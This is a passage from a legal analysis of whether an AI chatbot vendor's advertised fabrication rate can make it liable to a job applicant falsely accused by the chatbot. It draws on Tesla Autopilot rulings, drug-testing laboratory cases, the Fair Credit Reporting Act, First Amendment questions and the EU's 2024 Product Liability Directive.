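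Other states may not go even that far. In April 2019, a Tesla driver using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, looked down for a dropped phone. His car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla over its statements about Autopilot. They had not relied on those statements themselves but argued that the driver's reliance was enough, citing *Randi W.* The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) dismissed that claim, holding that Florida law requires the plaintiff's own reliance, even after a death.

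Tesla's marketing still mattered to the rest of the case. The judge let the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. The driver's testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision counted against Tesla's argument that he alone was responsible (Stempel, 2025). The judge also allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, citing public statements by Tesla that "arguably misrepresented the risk and limitations of the Autopilot system".

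In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Kuai Keji (快科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the $200 million in punitive damages. Whatever happens on appeal, the case shows how a company's promises can help people who never heard them. The plaintiffs could not sue over the promises, but they could use them as evidence in their claim about the product.

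Liability for deliberate false statements extends to more people than liability for careless ones. Field (2025), in *Tesla Faces Fraud Claims Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, reports that a California state judge let fraud claims against Tesla proceed over the death of a 15-year-old passenger in his family's pickup truck. The claims concern what Tesla's statements led the other driver to believe. An applicant might more easily bring a similar claim against a vendor that knew its advertised error rate was false, but would still have to overcome the limit to physical harm.

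### Laboratories and background checks

Some courts have protected people in the applicant's position without relying on any advertising. In 2007 a laboratory under contract to Orange County, New York, reported that Eric Landon's saliva had tested positive for marijuana. A blood test he had elsewhere the same day was negative. He said that because of the laboratory's report he lost a promised job and a prospective marriage, and spent months facing possible imprisonment. New York's highest court voted four to three to let him sue the laboratory for negligence, according to Claims Journal's *New York Court Allows Negligence Claim on Drug Tester* (2013).

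The court held that the laboratory owed Landon a duty to follow professional standards, even though he had no contract with it, had not relied on its report and had no physical injury. *Lab Conducting Blood Tests for Drugs Owed Duty of Care to Plaintiff* (Freeman, 2013) summarises two of the court's reasons: a false result could have severe consequences for him, and the laboratory was in the best position to prevent one. An AI vendor is also in a much better position than the applicant to prevent fabrications.

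The Kansas Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Berry v. National Medical Services, Inc* (2011), where the defendants had made something like an accuracy claim. A nurse in a monitoring programme for alcohol dependency had two positive urine tests and eventually lost her licence. The testing companies claimed that a reading of 500 nanograms per millilitre proved intentional drinking, and her readings were 2,200 and 290. The court did not need this claim to find a duty, which it based on foreseeability, since anyone could predict that an inaccurate result would hurt the person tested. The claim could still help the nurse prove carelessness if the science did not support it.

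A dissenting judge in *Berry v. National Medical Services, Inc.* thought the duty was unnecessary because Berry could have challenged the results through the nursing board and had abandoned that process. The applicant has no such process and may never learn that there is a result to challenge.

These decisions are the applicant's best support for a duty, but a general chatbot is not much like a laboratory. A laboratory tests one sample from one known person and reports to a client who will act on the result. A court can also judge its work against professional standards. A chatbot answers questions about anything, and no comparable standards cover what it writes about strangers. A company that sells AI-written reports on named job applicants is much closer to the laboratory.

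In *Braverman v Bendiner & Schlesinger, Inc*, the New York Appellate Division also declined to extend a laboratory's duty beyond accuracy to include a duty to warn (New York Appellate Digest, 2014). The plaintiffs accepted that their test results were right but argued that the reports should have carried a disclaimer, because the tests were for clinical use and unsuitable for court. By analogy, a vendor's duty to the applicant would concern the accuracy of what the chatbot said about the applicant, and a better disclaimer would not discharge it.

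Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, marketing already helps determine what a company owes to the people it describes. The Act covers companies that supply information about people for purposes such as hiring. These companies must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", and the person described can sue if they do not. Whether the Act applies depends partly on how the company expects its customers to use the information, and its advertising is good evidence of that.

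In 2012, the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over profiles it had marketed to recruiters. Its terms said that customers must not use the profiles for hiring, but the FTC alleged that it had not made sure its existing subscribers complied. The vendor of a general chatbot can plausibly say that it does not sell background reports, but that argument would be weaker if it advertised the chatbot to employers for screening applicants. Even then, the advertising would determine only whether the Act applied, and the Act would set the standard of care.

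### What an accuracy claim can prove

The applicant could make three different uses of the vendor's accuracy claims, and existing law supports them to very different degrees.

The most modest approach is to treat the claims as evidence of what the vendor knew and what it could have done. The false figure of one in 100,000 proves more or less depending on where it came from. If the vendor achieved that rate in an honest test, a much safer product was probably feasible, at least for the kinds of questions in the test. If its own tests showed one in 1,000, the vendor knew the truth and hid it. If it never tested, it was careless about its advertising, but that is weak evidence of whether anyone could have built a better chatbot. Ordinary negligence law allows all of this evidence.

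More ambitiously, the applicant could use the vendor's accuracy claims to try to stop it from arguing that no reasonable reader would have believed the output. This would probably fail, because estoppel, the legal doctrine that holds people to their earlier statements, generally protects only those who relied on them. But a court can consider the advertising when it decides whether the argument has merit, as Musser and colleagues urged in *Walters*.

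*Hanberry* supports this. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was mere opinion. The California Court of Appeal answered that the seal's purpose was to induce people to buy, so Hearst was "in poor position to argue" that its endorsement could not have done so. A vendor that advertises a rate of one fabricated accusation per 100,000 answers is in a similarly poor position to argue that nobody would take an accusation seriously. This argument against the vendor is strongest when the person who read the output had seen the advertised rate.

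In negligence law, the standard of care is what a reasonable company would have done, and a company's own higher target is only evidence of that. The original argument makes the most ambitious use of accuracy claims by having the claims themselves set the standard, as contract law does for buyers through express warranties.

Setting the standard this way would also conflict with *Gertz*, which requires fault. Suppose the vendor had taken every feasible precaution and its chatbot still fabricated one accusation per 1,000 answers. Making the vendor pay the applicant because it missed its advertised rate would hold it liable for a statement that no reasonable care could have prevented. Publishing a false rate was careless, but correcting the advertisement would not have saved the applicant's job if the employer still believed the chatbot's answer.

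The choice of standard also affects who can prove causation. If the advertised rate is the standard, 990 of the 1,000 fabricated accusations should not have happened. Nobody can tell which 990, but each person accused can say there is a 99% chance that theirs was one of them. Under ordinary negligence, the comparison is with the best product the vendor could reasonably have built. If that product would have fabricated F accusations in a million answers, and would have added no new ones, then:

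share of accusations that reasonable care would have prevented = (1,000 − F) / 1,000

If F is 200, care would have prevented 80% of the accusations, so it more likely than not would have prevented any given one. If F is 600, the share is 40%, and an applicant with no other evidence would lose. Replacing F with the advertised figure of 10 would let every applicant win, including the 600 who would have been accused under any feasible product.

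### Four people affected by the same false figure

A subscriber who read the false figure before paying has the clearest claim, because the figure is specific, the subscriber relied on it, and the vendor missed it by a factor of 100. In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), misrepresentation claims survived an early challenge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California because the complaint alleged reliance on at least one misleading statement. But the subscriber's loss may be small. At the real rate, someone who asks 200 questions a year would see a fabricated accusation about once every five years, so most subscribers could complain only that they had paid too much for a product less reliable than advertised.

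A subscriber who never read the advertised accuracy figure would normally lose for lack of reliance, though courts sometimes infer reliance. *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) describes a ruling that buyers of Tesla's driver-assistance packages had probably seen the claims on its website. Tesla has no independent dealers, and its Autopilot page was the main written source of information about an expensive purchase. Chatbot subscribers also sign up directly with the vendor, but a subscription costs much less, and many people will have decided to subscribe after using a free version or hearing about it from friends.

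Suppose a recruitment agency subscribes to the chatbot and forwards its answer to an employer that has seen neither the advertisement nor the footer. The employer relied on the false accusation, so it could try a claim for negligent misrepresentation over the output. However, the law limits who can recover purely financial losses. The law firm Severson discusses this limit in its account of a claim about a label certifying that chickens had been humanely raised. The buyer had no physical injury and so could not rely on *Hanberry*, and the alternative claim was open only to people for whom the defendant had intended the information. The employer would have to show that the vendor also intended its answers for its subscribers' clients.

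The person accused is the least able to use the advertisement directly, despite suffering the most harm, because they did not buy the product, read the accuracy figure or rely on the answer. Their main claim is still defamation, and the false figure is evidence of what the vendor knew and what it expected readers to believe.

### Vendors that promise nothing

If accuracy claims set the standard of care, a vendor could lower its standard by making none. Suppose two vendors sell chatbots built on the same model, and each chatbot fabricates 1,000 accusations. One vendor advertised a fabrication rate of one in 100,000, and the other advertised nothing. It would be strange if only the people accused by the first chatbot could recover damages, when both groups suffered the same injuries and nobody in either group had seen an advertisement.

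This seems to me a decisive objection to letting accuracy claims alone set the standard of care, but a much weaker objection to using them as evidence. If every vendor owes reasonable care whatever it advertises, an accuracy claim can help prove that a vendor fell short, and a vendor that makes no such claim avoids only that evidence.

The defendants in *Randi W.* raised a related worry, that employers would stop writing references if courts made them liable for misleading ones. The California Supreme Court accepted that employers could write a "no comment" letter instead, and quoted its own earlier statement that "the absence of a duty to speak does not entitle one to speak falsely". A former employer that writes such a letter says nothing false about anyone, whereas a vendor that withdraws its advertising still has a chatbot producing false statements to employers that people have convictions.

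Some vendors might still stop publishing accuracy figures to avoid creating evidence against themselves, and buyers would then know less. That would be a real loss, though not a large one if the vendors could not support the figures they dropped.

### Whether candour would count against a vendor

A vendor that publishes a rate of one fabricated accusation per 1,000 answers creates evidence that it knew of the problem. A rival that never measured its rate might look more innocent in court. If judges treated such disclosure as an admission of carelessness, vendors would have good reason to test and disclose less.

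American federal courts deal with a similar problem by generally barring plaintiffs from using safety measures a company took after an injury as proof that it had been negligent, partly because allowing such evidence would discourage improvements. The rule would apply to a warning the vendor added after the applicant complained, but not to a figure published earlier, so the court would have to judge what that figure proves.

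Disclosing an honest accuracy figure should usually help the vendor. In the worked example, an employer that knew the real rate would see that an accusation was as likely to be false as true, and would have a strong reason to check it. Disclosing the rate is therefore a useful precaution, unlike a footer that merely says the product can make mistakes. The vendor must still take other reasonable precautions, but it has done more for the applicant than the rival that never tested its product.

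*Randi W.* also gives vendors a reason to disclose more. The court treated the officials' letters as misleading half-truths because they offered praise but left out facts that seriously qualified it. By the same reasoning, claiming a low average error rate is a half-truth if the vendor knows that its chatbot is much less accurate about little-known people.

### Free speech and the status of AI output

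Liability could also make vendors withhold true information. The vendor in the example could most simply avoid the 1,000 false accusations by refusing every question about misconduct, but that would also suppress the 1,000 true ones.

It is unclear how far the First Amendment protects vendors from this pressure, because courts have not settled whether AI output is speech or, if it is, whose speech it is. Musser and colleagues set out several possibilities. The output might be the vendor's own corporate speech, or the vendor's choices about what its model may say might count as protected editorial decisions. Offering the model might also be expression by its programmers, since courts have protected the publication of computer code.

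In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. She wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that stage, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the question open.

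Whether AI output is speech affects the fault standard as well as whether vendors can defeat these claims altogether. If it is not speech, a vendor may lose the protection of the fault requirement in *Gertz*, and a state could try to make the vendor pay for every false accusation, even if it had been careful. Users' right to receive information might still limit such a law, which is one reason Musser and colleagues would keep the fault requirement.

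The vendor's advertising is commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect when it is false or misleading. If the one-in-100,000 figure is false or misleading, a court can punish the vendor for advertising it without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. The constitutional difficulty begins when the court uses that figure to hold the vendor liable for what the chatbot wrote about the applicant.

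Basing the standard of care on advertising would also have a practical drawback, since it would mainly encourage vendors to rewrite their advertisements. Henderson and colleagues, who oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, want the law to encourage specific technical measures that make models more trustworthy. A standard based on feasible precautions would do that by giving vendors a reason to check each generated accusation against its sources.

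### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European product law comes closer to accepting the applicant's argument, but not for the applicant's kind of harm. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. A substantial update to an older system can bring it under the new rules.

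A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product. The test concerns what the public at large may expect. The injured person need not have bought the product or seen its advertising, and need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A company's promises can therefore raise the standard of safety it owes to people who never heard them, which is close to what the applicant wants to establish.

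A manufacturer that made no accuracy claims could still be liable, because presentation is only one of the circumstances considered in deciding whether a product is defective, along with its technical features and reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

But the directive compensates individuals only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Its preamble excludes claims for purely financial loss, and the directive does not cover reputational harm. The applicant could not recover anything under it for the lost job or damaged reputation. A business such as Wolf River Electric could not use the directive at all.

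Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. If the false accusation caused the applicant a diagnosed depressive illness, the applicant could try to bring a claim. The vendor would reply that the harm came from information, which the preamble says is not a product. The EU's highest court took a similar view of the 1985 directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

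A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its software writes the false statement, and the directive covers defective software. National courts will have to decide whether a fabricated criminal conviction is a defect in the program or bad information it supplied.
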